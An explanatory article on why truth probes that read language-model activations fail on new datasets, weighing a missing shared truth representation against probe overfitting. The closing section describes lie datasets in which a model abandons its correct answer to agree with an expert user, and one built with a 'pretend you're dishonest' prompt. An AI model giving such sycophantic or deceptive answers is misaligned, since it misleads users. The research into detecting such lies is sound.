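# Why Truth Probes Fail on New Datasets: Missing Shared Truth Representation or Probe Overfitting

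## Truth probes and the two explanations for failed transfer

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether the statement the model is processing is true. Researchers build these probes to learn what language models represent, and some hope to develop a lie detector that catches falsehoods even when the model sounds confident. Many truth probes score almost perfectly on new statements of the kind they were trained on but perform at chance or worse on other kinds. Researchers disagree about whether the model lacks a representation of truth that covers both kinds of statement or has one that the probe's training failed to find.

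### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from its old vector and those of the tokens before it. The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examines Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct most closely, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector.

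A researcher feeds the model the true statement "The city of Paris is in France." and the false variant "The city of Paris is in Australia." From each sentence, the researcher copies the vector for the closing full stop at one chosen layer, then labels it 1 for the true statement or 0 for the false one. The full stop's vector can reflect the whole sentence, but the vector for "Paris" cannot reflect the country, because information in these models moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built a dataset from this template, with one true and one false statement per city. They drew the false countries with the same frequencies as the true ones, so an ending in "China" does not help predict the label.

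A linear probe is about the simplest classifier that could work on such data. Write h for the activation vector of a statement and μ for the average vector over the training statements. The probe consists of a list of weights w, one per activation, and its estimate of the probability that the statement is true is

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The dot product multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The weight vector w is an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the score increases with how far along the arrow a statement lies. A direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate is called a truth direction. Logistic regression, the most common method for finding one, chooses the w that minimises a smooth penalty on the training statements, which is largest for confident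 mistakes.

Researchers test a probe on statements held out of its training data. Poulis and colleagues split 1,594 statements about cities into 1,116 for training and 478 for testing. They report the result as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value near 0 means that the probe separates true from false statements almost perfectly but gives the false ones higher scores. AUROC depends only on the ranking, whereas accuracy also depends on the threshold, the score above which the probe classifies a statement as true.

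A probe's source is the dataset it is trained on, and a target is a different dataset it is tested on. Transfer is how well the probe performs on the target.

### Azaria and Mitchell's probes and the word "not"

The dispute began in April 2023, when Azaria and Mitchell posted *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They expected language models to have an internal truth signal because it would help predict text. For example, text after "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to correct the misconception, while text after "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to go on to the other planets.

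Azaria and Mitchell wrote and collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. Their classifier was a small nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers. They tested it on each topic after training it on the other five, so it could not rely on vocabulary specific to the test topic. Average accuracy at each model's best layer was 71% for Facebook's open model OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. The same classifier averaged 54% on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model.

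Two months later, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model, and added a test that any probe for truth should pass. They negated statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example, and tested the probes on the negated versions. The table gives accuracies at three layers. About half the negated statements are true, so guessing would score about 0.5.

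| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.826 |
| Negated facts, no negated set in training | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.408 |
| Negated facts, negated company statements in training | 0.601 | 0.568 | 0.526 |
| Companies | 0.742 | 0.766 | 0.722 |
| Negated companies, no negated set in training | 0.431 | 0.460 | 0.555 |
| Negated companies, negated facts in training | 0.596 | 0.629 | 0.567 |

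The accuracies below 0.5 are more informative than chance accuracy would be. Reversing the probe's predictions on the negated facts at layer 52 would give 63% accuracy, so the probe's output was related to truth, but with the wrong sign. Adding negated statements from another topic to the training data removed the reversal but raised accuracy only slightly above chance, even though the training data now included the affirmative version of every test statement.

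Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that accompanies truth in the training statements. Their conclusion about the probes leaves open what the model represents. The second round of training put little pressure on the probes to find a general solution, since the 550 negated company statements made up roughly 3% of the training data. According to Poulis and colleagues, Bürger and colleagues later attributed the negation failure to a two-dimensional truth subspace, in which a probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the wrong direction.

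### Missing shared representation and probe overfitting

Later authors asked the question more generally. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, asked whether probes capture a model's factual awareness or only spurious patterns in particular datasets. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, asked whether poor transfer is an artefact of training or an intrinsic limitation. They favoured the second explanation because they found that probe directions were nearly orthogonal across tasks.

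Under the missing shared representation explanation, no single direction at the layer in question separates true from false items in both source and target *for a common reason*. A direction can separate the items in both datasets without a common reason. Suppose one activation separates true from false in the source and stays constant in the target, while another separates them in the target and stays constant in the source. Their sum separates the items in both datasets, but it only combines two dataset-specific directions and would not work on a third dataset.

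Under the probe overfitting explanation, a shared truth direction exists, but the source-trained probe either missed it or found it and put the cut-off in the wrong place. This is broader than the textbook sense of overfitting, which usually means fitting noise. Probe overfitting can happen in four ways, each with different observable effects.

*Fitting noise.* With 4,096 weights and only 1,116 training statements, a linear probe can in general reproduce any labelling whatever, including a random one, so a perfect score on the training statements proves nothing. Azaria and Mitchell checked for this by shuffling their labels. Their classifier reached 62.5% on the shuffled training data against 86.4% on the real data, from which they inferred that it could not simply memorise. (It trained for only five passes through the data, which also limits memorising.)

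A probe may rely on a *nuisance feature*, a property other than truth that happens to correlate with truth in the source dataset. For the city statements, Marks and Tegmark suggest that this feature could be close association. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, so a strong association between city and country indicates a true statement when the statement is affirmative and a false one when it is negated. They measured a related feature, the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to each statement, and found that its correlation with truth was 0.85 on the city statements and −0.63 on their negations. A probe that followed such a feature would appear highly accurate on the city statements and inverted on their negations.

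Levinstein and Herrmann doubted that better data could remove every such property. Researchers can only train on statements they can label with confidence, and those statements also tend to be widely believed, easy to verify and found in textbooks. They compared the probe to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand, and so calls a cow on sand a camel.

Marks and Tegmark describe a way a probe can fail to transfer even when no nuisance feature is correlated with truth. Suppose truth moves the activations by +1 or −1 along (1, 0), while sentence length, unrelated to truth, adds varying amounts of (1, 1). Reading along (1, 0) mixes length into the score, whereas reading along (1, −1) cancels it exactly. Logistic regression therefore tilts towards (1, −1), which separates true from false statements better on the source. In a target dataset where length is constant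 but another property varies along (0, 1), the tilted direction mixes that property into the score, while (1, 0) ignores it and separates truth cleanly.

A probe can rank target items well but have its threshold in the wrong place. Azaria and Mitchell found this when they tested their classifier on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated. At layer 28, the AUROC was 0.76 but accuracy was only 64%, because the classifier labelled far too many sentences as true. They used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, about 0.88 instead of 0.5, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71% with no change to the probe's direction. This fix requires some labelled items from the target dataset.

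Testing a probe on held-out statements from its source dataset detects only overfitting to noise. The 478 held-out city statements share a template with the 1,116 in training. Accidents of the training sample will not recur in them, but the link between association and truth will, as will the variation that the probe tilted to cancel and the offset that fixed its threshold. In an extreme case from Poulis and colleagues, probes trained on affirmative city statements reached near-perfect held-out AUROC from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on the negated versions was about 0. Holding out a whole topic, as Azaria and Mitchell did, is a stricter test because it also detects reliance on features tied to one subject. It could not detect the negation problem because their six topics contained hardly any negated statements.

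A low score on the target dataset is also ambiguous. Liu and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe reached 82% accuracy on that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others. They took the near-chance figure to mean that the probe's boundary held no truthfulness information. Accuracy alone cannot establish that, since a probe with a useful direction and a badly placed threshold could get the same score. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, object to inferring a missing truth direction from failed transfer, because the direction may exist and the probe may not have found it. They add that successful transfer does not rule out dataset-specific directions either, since these can exist alongside a general one.

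### When the model may not encode truth on the target

Both explanations assume that the model represents whether statements in the target dataset are true, but sometimes it may not. A model that cannot work out whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 has no truth value to represent, so no probe will recover one. Researchers can check for this by training and testing a probe on the target dataset itself. Marks and Tegmark use such a probe as an "oracle" baseline, which indicates how much a linear probe could read there.

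Poulis and colleagues found both outcomes of this check in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of their tasks asks about two cities, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." Another requires actual counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on the two-city task had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city task, where a target-trained probe reached 0.82. Truth was readable on the five-city task but the source-trained probe did not detect it, so one of the two explanations has to apply. On arithmetic with three operations, under a prompt that asks whether the equation is correct, even the target-trained probe reached only 0.59, so poor transfer to that task is not evidence for either explanation.

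A target-trained probe can score well by exploiting nuisance features of the target, so a high score doesn't prove that the model represents truth there. A low score shows only that one kind of classifier found little at one token and one layer. For example, suppose two activations are each either 1 or −1, and a statement is true exactly when they match. Truth is then fully recoverable from the activations, yet no linear direction separates true from false. Failing to find a linear direction therefore doesn't show that the model has no representation of truth, and missing shared representation, as defined above, is only a claim about directions. Poulis and colleagues and Ying and colleagues both acknowledge that their methods could miss a non-linear encoding. Using a more flexible classifier doesn't by itself solve the problem, since the probes that failed on negation in 2023 were non-linear.

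### The truth of a statement and the correctness of an answer

Studies of transfer label either whether a sentence written by someone else is true, as in the Paris example, or whether the model's own answer to a question is correct. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) uses the second kind of label. The model replies freely to questions such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?", and each reply is labelled by comparing it with a reference answer. Azizian and colleagues do much the same. Marks and Tegmark exclude answer correctness from their definition of truth, arguing that "What country is Paris in? France" is not a statement and has no truth value.

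A statement about Paris has the same label for every model, but the label of an answer depends on which model gave it. Models get hard questions wrong more often, so a correctness probe can do well by detecting that a question is hard. Orgad and colleagues' results on trivia questions with Mistral-7b-instruct fit this. A probe at the end of the question, before the model had begun its reply, had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.85 at the tokens containing the answer. The earlier signal cannot concern the truth of a particular answer, and Orgad and colleagues suggest that it reflects the model's general ability to answer the question.

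Liu and colleagues' data fall in between. Their items are mostly questions with answers attached, but the wrong answers came from other answer options or from another language model, so the probed model is given an answer it did not produce.

These differences in labels explain some of the apparent disagreement in the literature. Orgad and colleagues used correctness probes on ten datasets and concluded that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth", while Marks and Tegmark used short factual statements to argue for a common truth direction in larger models. When a probe trained on city statements fails on trivia answers, both the dataset and the quantity it has to predict have changed. Even if the model had no direction shared by those two tasks, that would be weak evidence on whether it represents the truth of statements in one way or several.

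## What simple geometric models predict

We don't know in advance whether a language model has a shared truth direction, so when a probe fails on a new dataset, we can't directly check which explanation is right. In an invented dataset with two or three coordinates, we choose which coordinate encodes truth, so we know why a probe fails. A few such examples show what scores result from a missing shared direction and from probe overfitting, and that some scores fit both explanations.

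### The AUROC of a direction

Suppose the activations are shifted so that true statements average m and false ones average −m. Suppose also that each class has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around its average, with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. A probe with direction w then gives true statements normally distributed scores with mean w·m and variance wᵀΣw, and false statements normally distributed scores with mean −w·m and the same variance.

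The difference between the scores of a random true statement and a random false one is itself normal, with mean 2w·m and variance 2wᵀΣw. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUROC(w) = Φ(√2 w·m / √(wᵀΣw)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A direction at right angles to m scores Φ(0) = 0.5, and a direction with negative w·m scores below 0.5.

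Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use the same textbook formula. They point out that it requires only the scores along w to be Gaussian, a much weaker condition than requiring the activations to be Gaussian in thousands of dimensions. In their data, the scores within each class were largely normal, and the measured AUROCs mostly lay on the predicted curve. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied probes that separate factual from hallucinated answers, and a statistical test rejected normality for both classes in all nine pairings of model and dataset. Their datasets held between 4,135 and 20,000 examples, enough for such a test to detect modest departures from normality. The skew was mild, but some distributions were clearly flatter than a bell curve, so the formula is an approximation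 for real activations.

If Σ is the identity matrix (every coordinate has variance 1 and none are correlated) and w is the source's m, then the AUROC on the target is Φ(√2 · |m| · cos θ), where |m| is the length of the target's mean and θ is the angle between the two means. Two nearly orthogonal probes can therefore transfer well if the target's classes are far enough apart. At a cosine of 0.1, a target with |m| = 1 gives a transfer AUROC of 0.56, and one with |m| = 10 gives 0.92. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) derives the same dependence on |m| and cos θ for a classifier's error rate.

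### A shared feature that the probe misses

The remaining examples use identity covariance. The first coordinate represents truth, and the second represents a nuisance feature that accompanies truth in the source and falsehood in the target. For affirmative and negated city statements, the nuisance might be the association between a city and a country. The source mean is (1, 2) and the target mean is (1, −2).

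The difference of means on the source is (2, 4), which has the same direction as (1, 2). Marks and Tegmark prove that with unlimited data and equal covariance in both classes, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹ times the difference of means. Here that is also (1, 2), so logistic regression doesn't tilt away from correlated features as it otherwise would. On the source, this probe has an AUROC of Φ(√10), about 0.999. On the target, w·m is 1 − 4 = −3, and the AUROC falls to 0.03. Yet the direction (1, 0) has an AUROC of 0.92 on both datasets.

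More source data would not help, because (1, 2) really is the best direction for the source. The nuisance coordinate alone scores 0.998 there, well above the truth coordinate. Making the nuisance weaker or stronger gives a range of outcomes:

| Nuisance strength (truth = 1) | Source probe on source | Source probe on target | Direction (1, 0) on either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
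| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

The probe becomes more accurate on its training dataset as it becomes less accurate on new ones, even though the shared truth feature is equally available in every row. When the nuisance feature is exactly as strong as the truth feature, accuracy on new datasets is at chance.

Marks and Tegmark apply the same reasoning to real activations. They imagine one feature that correlates with truth in two datasets and another whose correlation changes sign between them. They expect the datasets to separate along a common axis, at an angle, or in opposite directions, depending on which feature varies more. In LLaMA-2-13B, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions, while in LLaMA-2-70B they separated along a common axis. Training on both datasets is a possible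 remedy. An equal mixture of the two invented datasets has mean (1, 0), so the nuisance cancels and a probe trained on the mixture recovers the truth coordinate. This is why Marks and Tegmark trained some of their probes on statements together with their opposites.

### A direction that works without a shared feature

If the source and target datasets share no component, with means (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), each probe scores 0.998 on its own dataset and exactly 0.5 on the other. The summed direction (1, 1, 0) still scores Φ(2), about 0.98, on both, and a difference-of-means probe trained on an equal mixture of the two would learn this direction.

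Two datasets with no shared truth feature can match two datasets that share one in geometry as well as in score. Suppose two datasets have means (√2, √2) and (√2, −√2), where the first coordinate is truth and the second is an equally strong nuisance that flips sign between datasets. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns these means into (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are the means in the example with nothing in common. The two cases are the same points in different coordinates, so no analysis of these two datasets alone can tell them apart.

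Success on every training dataset is therefore weak evidence of a shared feature, and adding datasets strengthens it less than one might expect. If the means of k datasets are linearly independent, which is easy to satisfy in 4,096 dimensions, some direction w has a positive w·m on all of them, and the only question is how well it separates each one. For k unrelated features of equal strength |m|, the summed direction scores Φ(√2 |m| / √k) on each dataset. With ten datasets, that is 0.81 for |m| = 2, which might look suspicious, but 0.99 for |m| = 5. An |m| of 5 is plausible, because Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte report a Fisher distance of more than 20 on every dataset they used, which implies |m| > 10 if the covariance is the identity. Such estimates tend to be too high when there are thousands of dimensions, but even half the implied value would give an |m| of at least 5.

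This argument applies to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their kinds of truth and took its good scores as confirmation that general truth directions exist. Later in the paper, they suggest that their general direction may have failed to steer the model because it is a superposition of domain-specific directions. If so, the joint probe's success is not evidence of a common representation.

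A dataset not used in training provides a better test. On a third dataset with mean (0, 0, 2), the summed direction scores 0.5, whereas a truth coordinate common to all three datasets would still separate the statements. But if the third dataset resembled the target in topic or wording and so had mean (0, 2, 1), the summed direction would score 0.98 and pass. A probe can also fail when a shared truth coordinate exists, as happens if every training dataset has mean (1, 2) and the unseen one has mean (1, −2). An unseen dataset is most informative when the suspected nuisances vary across the training datasets and the unseen dataset shares none of them with any one training dataset.

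### More weights than statements

In two or three dimensions, a probe can only go wrong by following a real feature of the data, but in thousands of dimensions it can also fit chance patterns. For example, a probe with 4,096 weights can reproduce any labelling of 1,116 statements. It is enough to find a weight vector w whose dot product with each statement's vector is +1 or −1, depending on the label. This gives 1,116 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns, which have a solution if no statement's vector is a linear combination of the others.

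A classifier only has to get the signs right, so it can fit more examples than a model that must match exact values. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) restates a result by Thomas Cover that, for large samples, a linear boundary can almost certainly separate balanced random labels when there are fewer than two examples per dimension. A probe on 4,096 activations could therefore be expected to fit random labels perfectly on datasets of up to about 8,192 statements. Candès and Sur show that when labels depend on the data, separation persists in even larger samples.

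When the training statements are perfectly separable, logistic regression also has no best-fitting weights. Doubling a separating w always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit unless the researcher stops training early or penalizes their size. Many directions separate the training statements perfectly, and the training procedure determines which one the probe uses. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, with activations of about 4,000 dimensions, a penalty raised average AUROC on held-out data from 0.928 to 0.952.

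In the Gaussian model with identity covariance, a difference-of-means probe trained on n statements in d dimensions equals m plus a random error of squared length about d/n, here 3.7. For |m| = 2, this error lowers the held-out AUROC from 0.998 to 0.98. On a target dataset, it also pulls the AUROC towards 0.5 but does not reverse the probe's ranking. Random error therefore cannot explain a probe that is near perfect on held-out source statements and inverted on a target, unless the target varies a lot along directions in which the source hardly varies. Errors in the weights along those directions barely affect the probe's performance on the source. This exception may apply in practice, because Ying and colleagues estimate that their activations, with 8,192 coordinates, have fewer than 100 effective dimensions, which leaves thousands of directions in which the source data barely constrain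 the weights.

Researchers usually use random labels to test how well a probe can fit accidental patterns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in a vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real task was much weaker evidence that ELMo encodes grammar.

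Hewitt and Liang's control task depends on recurring words, since a probe that has memorised a word's random label can use it again on held-out text. Most truth datasets contain each statement only once. If a researcher shuffles the labels of the city statements, a probe will score about 0.5 on held-out statements, which gives little evidence about what the real probe reads. Giving each country a random label would come closer to their test. Even then, according to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), a lookup table solves a control task best, so low control accuracy partly reflects how hard it is to read a word's identity from the activations.

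Shuffling also destroys any link between the labels and a nuisance feature, so the probe that scored 0.999 and 0.03 above would pass a random-label control. A more specific control preserves the link between the labels and the suspected nuisance and randomises everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that might have relied on a state's position in a chain of reasoning. It shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, so a control probe can learn only each position's success rate. The real probes beat the control by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. For truth probes, one could shuffle labels among statements with equal association between subject and object. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) instead subtracts a "floor", the score that simple inputs such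 as the text already give. When this method was applied to four well-known probing studies, one of them about truth, some claims held up and others were largely explained by the text itself.

### Why a model might learn a truth direction

The examples assume the coordinates exist. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) try to explain why training would produce a truth coordinate and how the model would compute it. They hypothesize that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If so, a model that detects one false statement can predict the text better by assigning higher probability to further false statements.

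The evidence for the hypothesis comes from a corpus of 2,913 news articles with labels for the events they mention. About 2% of the events are labeled "certain-false", and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as expected by chance. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because labels of this type record whether the text presents an event as having happened. For example, an article that correctly reports that a minister did not resign contains a "certain-false" event without saying anything false.

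To study the mechanism, they built a small artificial language. Each training sequence has four tokens that form two subject-attribute pairs, such as "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ both attributes in a sequence are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that works out from the first pair whether the sequence is truthful can predict the last token better. With many possible attributes, this lowers the average loss on that token by the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ, which is one bit at ρ = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99.

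The model is a one-layer transformer. After training, its weights convert the first subject into a positive signal for its correct attribute and a negative signal for the subject itself. They convert the attribute that follows into a positive signal for the subject it belongs to and a negative signal for the attribute itself. The model adds these four signals. If the attribute is correct, the positive and negative signals cancel in whole or in part, because they concern the same subject and the same attribute. If it is wrong, all four remain. The resulting vector is therefore shorter after a true pair than after a false one.

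Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can separate true from false at this stage, because the difference lies in the vector's length. The next operation, layer normalisation, divides the vector by that length. Suppose the squared length is 2 after a true pair and 6 after a false one, and one component equals 1 in both. Normalisation turns this component into 0.71 and 0.41, and a linear probe can now use it to separate true from false. In the model, the constant component is the vector that marks the token's position. Normalisation also amplifies the model's prediction after a true pair, so the model is more confident in what it has memorised when the context has been reliable.

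In a version with 512 subjects, trainable embeddings and ρ = 0.99, the model memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500. The theorems assume orthogonal embeddings and attention spread evenly over the tokens. The setup also treats the most frequent attribute in training as the true one, draws false attributes uniformly at random and always gives neighbouring statements the same truth value. Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. Small transformers with two to nine layers, trained on English sentences that the researchers had paired by truth value, also memorised facts first and encoded truth later.

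Evidence from large models is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the correct answer in a test sentence was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones, as the co-occurrence hypothesis predicts. In Pythia-6.9B, Ravfogel and colleagues found that truth became readable gradually over many layers. They found no sign that normalisation created the separation, so large models may produce a linear direction through a different step than the small model does.

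The theory does not predict a single truth direction across kinds of fact. The artificial language contains one relation between subjects and attributes, the English experiments trained on one relation at a time, and Ravfogel and colleagues leave generalisation between relations to future work. The mechanism could extend to all relations if they went through the same cancellation and normalisation, because the position component would then separate truth from falsehood for each of them. A common signal would help a model predict text if a falsehood about capitals made a falsehood about currencies more likely, but separate signals would work just as well if truth values agreed only within a topic.

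The mechanism has more trouble with negation because it computes whether a subject and an attribute belong together. "Paris is not in France" contains a matching pair, so the signals would cancel and the sentence would be classified as true unless a further step corrected for "not". A probe using this signal would show the same inversion on negations as the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues. The theory may therefore explain the origin of an association feature better than the origin of a truth feature.

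Yang and colleagues study sharing across contexts directly, though for concepts in general. They analyse a network that learns two binary features, shape and colour, and ask when the direction that separates squares from circles among red objects also does so among blue ones. Any difference between the two directions comes from an interaction component, which reverses sign between colours as the nuisance did in the example above. If ν is the squared strength of that component relative to the shared one, the cosine between the directions is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), which is −0.6 for the means (1, 2) and (1, −2). In a linear network with one hidden layer, training drives ν towards the geometric mean of its values in the inputs and in the training targets, so the directions align perfectly only if the inputs or the targets are free of interaction. Clean class labels are, but Yang and colleagues note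 that next-word prediction targets may not be, so truth directions may align only partly across kinds of fact. How far they align has to be measured, and Yang and colleagues tested images, bilingual word pairs and monkey visual cortex.

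## Transfer tables and angles between probes

Researchers usually measure how far truth directions agree across kinds of data by building a transfer table. They train one probe on each of several datasets and test every probe on every dataset. Seven datasets give 49 AUROCs. Seven of these are home scores, from testing a probe on held-out items from its own training dataset, and the other 42 are transfer scores. Each dataset's home score is the baseline for the transfer scores on that dataset.

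Researchers then compare the directions themselves, usually by the cosine of the angle between two probes' weight vectors. The cosine is 1 if the probes point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Much of the disagreement about truth probes is over whether finding that two probes fail on each other's data and are nearly at right angles is enough to conclude that the model encodes truth separately in the two datasets.

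### Seven question-answering tasks

Azizian and colleagues used seven datasets. Natural Questions and SimpleQA contain general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD test reading comprehension on general topics, BioASQ covers biology, SVAMP covers simple arithmetic, and GSM8K contains longer mathematical word problems. Three models (Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) answered the questions, and a language model judged whether each answer was correct. The probes were logistic regressions with a penalty on large weights, tuned by cross-validation on the source dataset. They used last-layer activations at the end of the answer. Using activations from one token earlier, or from 75% of the model's depth, gave similar results.

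In Qwen, most probes lost a lot of AUROC on datasets they were not trained on. The exceptions were probes trained on the factual recall sets TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which worked on one another's datasets. Biology and mathematics stayed isolated. Most cosines between probes were below 0.5, but the cosine between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes, which transferred well, was above 0.7. Across pairs of tasks, a higher cosine went with a smaller loss relative to a probe trained on the target task (r = 0.59). Training on a mixture of the other tasks did not close the gap with the target-trained probe. Azizian and colleagues concluded that language models probably have several geometries of truth, which are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

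The transfer failures are real, but the cosines between probes support the conclusion less than they seem to. Their correlation with transfer loss is 0.59, so they account for 35% of its variation. The p-value of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ overstates the evidence because all the points come from the same seven probes and each cosine counts twice, once for each direction of transfer.

Two probes can have a cosine below 0.5 even when they share the same true direction, because fitting noise lowers the cosine. In the Gaussian model with identity covariance, the random error in a difference-of-means probe has a squared length of about d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of training statements. Two probes trained on separate samples of the same dataset then have an expected cosine of about |m|²/(|m|² + d/n). With |m| = 2 and d/n = 3.7, as in the earlier example, the expected cosine is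 0.52, although both probes score 0.98 on new statements. Azizian and colleagues attribute the performance drops to low similarity, but overfitting would produce both low similarity and poor transfer.

On the other hand, two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would have a cosine of about ±0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 between two probes is far more than chance would give. This similarity need not come from truth, since activations vary mostly along a few directions, and probes for unrelated properties may also partly align with those directions.

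Azizian and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps similar points close together. The activations clustered mainly by task and only secondarily by whether the answer was right. They suggest that this separation between tasks explains the failures, but separation alone cannot lower an AUROC. If every activation in the target shifts by the same vector c, every score shifts by w · c, so the ranking and the AUROC do not change. Transfer worsens only if the direction of truth, or of the variation around it, also differs in the new cluster.

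### Probes that use different neurons

Azizian and colleagues trained a second set of probes with a penalty on the sum of their absolute weights (L1), which drives most weights to exactly zero. The activations that keep a non-zero weight are the probe's support. These sparse probes performed as well as the dense ones. The supports overlapped by less than 15% for most pairs of tasks, but by more than 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The researchers see the low overlap as interpretable evidence that the directions are orthogonal.

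But an L1 penalty selects among activations that carry the same information, and small differences between datasets can change the selection. Suppose the model writes one truth signal into two neurons, moving both by +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. In dataset A, the first neuron has noise of variance 0.25 and the second has noise of variance 1. In dataset B, the variances are swapped. If a researcher scales the neurons to equal variance and sets the penalty high enough, the probe for A keeps only the first neuron and the probe for B only the second. The probes share no neurons, so their cosine similarity is exactly 0. Each probe has an AUROC of 0.998 on its own dataset and still reaches 0.92 on the other, because both read the same feature.

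Real activations appear to be redundant in this way. Lee and colleagues trained hallucination probes with cross-validation, using an L1 penalty to select neurons in each fold. Only 4 of the top 20 neurons were common across folds, even though any two training folds share three quarters of their examples. A probe on 100 randomly chosen neurons reached an AUROC of 0.840. The overlap between folds is not directly comparable with the figures of Azizian and colleagues, who compared whole supports, but it shows that overlap can be low even when the task has not changed. Calibrating the 15% would require measuring the overlap between sparse probes trained on two halves of a single task's data.

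Supports also depend on the choice of axes. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have no nonzero coordinate in common. Rotating the space by 45 degrees turns them into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which both use every coordinate, yet the angle between them and all their scores stay the same. Disjoint supports are therefore evidence about individual neurons, but they are evidence about truth features only if we assume that the model gives each feature its own neurons.

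### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues ran a larger table on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, mostly with statements instead of the model's own answers. Their FLEED dataset has five parts, named for the initials:

| Truth type | Example of a true item |
|---|---|
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
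| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information (an acceptable act) |
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the claims for four of the types, about 1,200 per type, and then turned true claims into false ones by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. The researchers removed poor items by hand. The ethical part contains 4,000 short items from an existing dataset. For the four types written by Gemini, the activations come from text in which the claim is the probed model's reply to a request for a fact.

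They built two further datasets to separate truth from things that usually accompany it. For *sycophantic lying*, they asked the model multiple-choice science questions with no context, then asked again with a short biography of an expert user who states a preferred answer. They count it as a lie when the model abandons its original answer for the user's. An honest item has the same question and biography, but the user prefers the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting agreement. Only 8.5% of the questions produced such lies.

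*Expectation-inverted lying* uses true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell, placed after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." The user now expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie and a false one as compliance, making the labels the reverse of factual truth.

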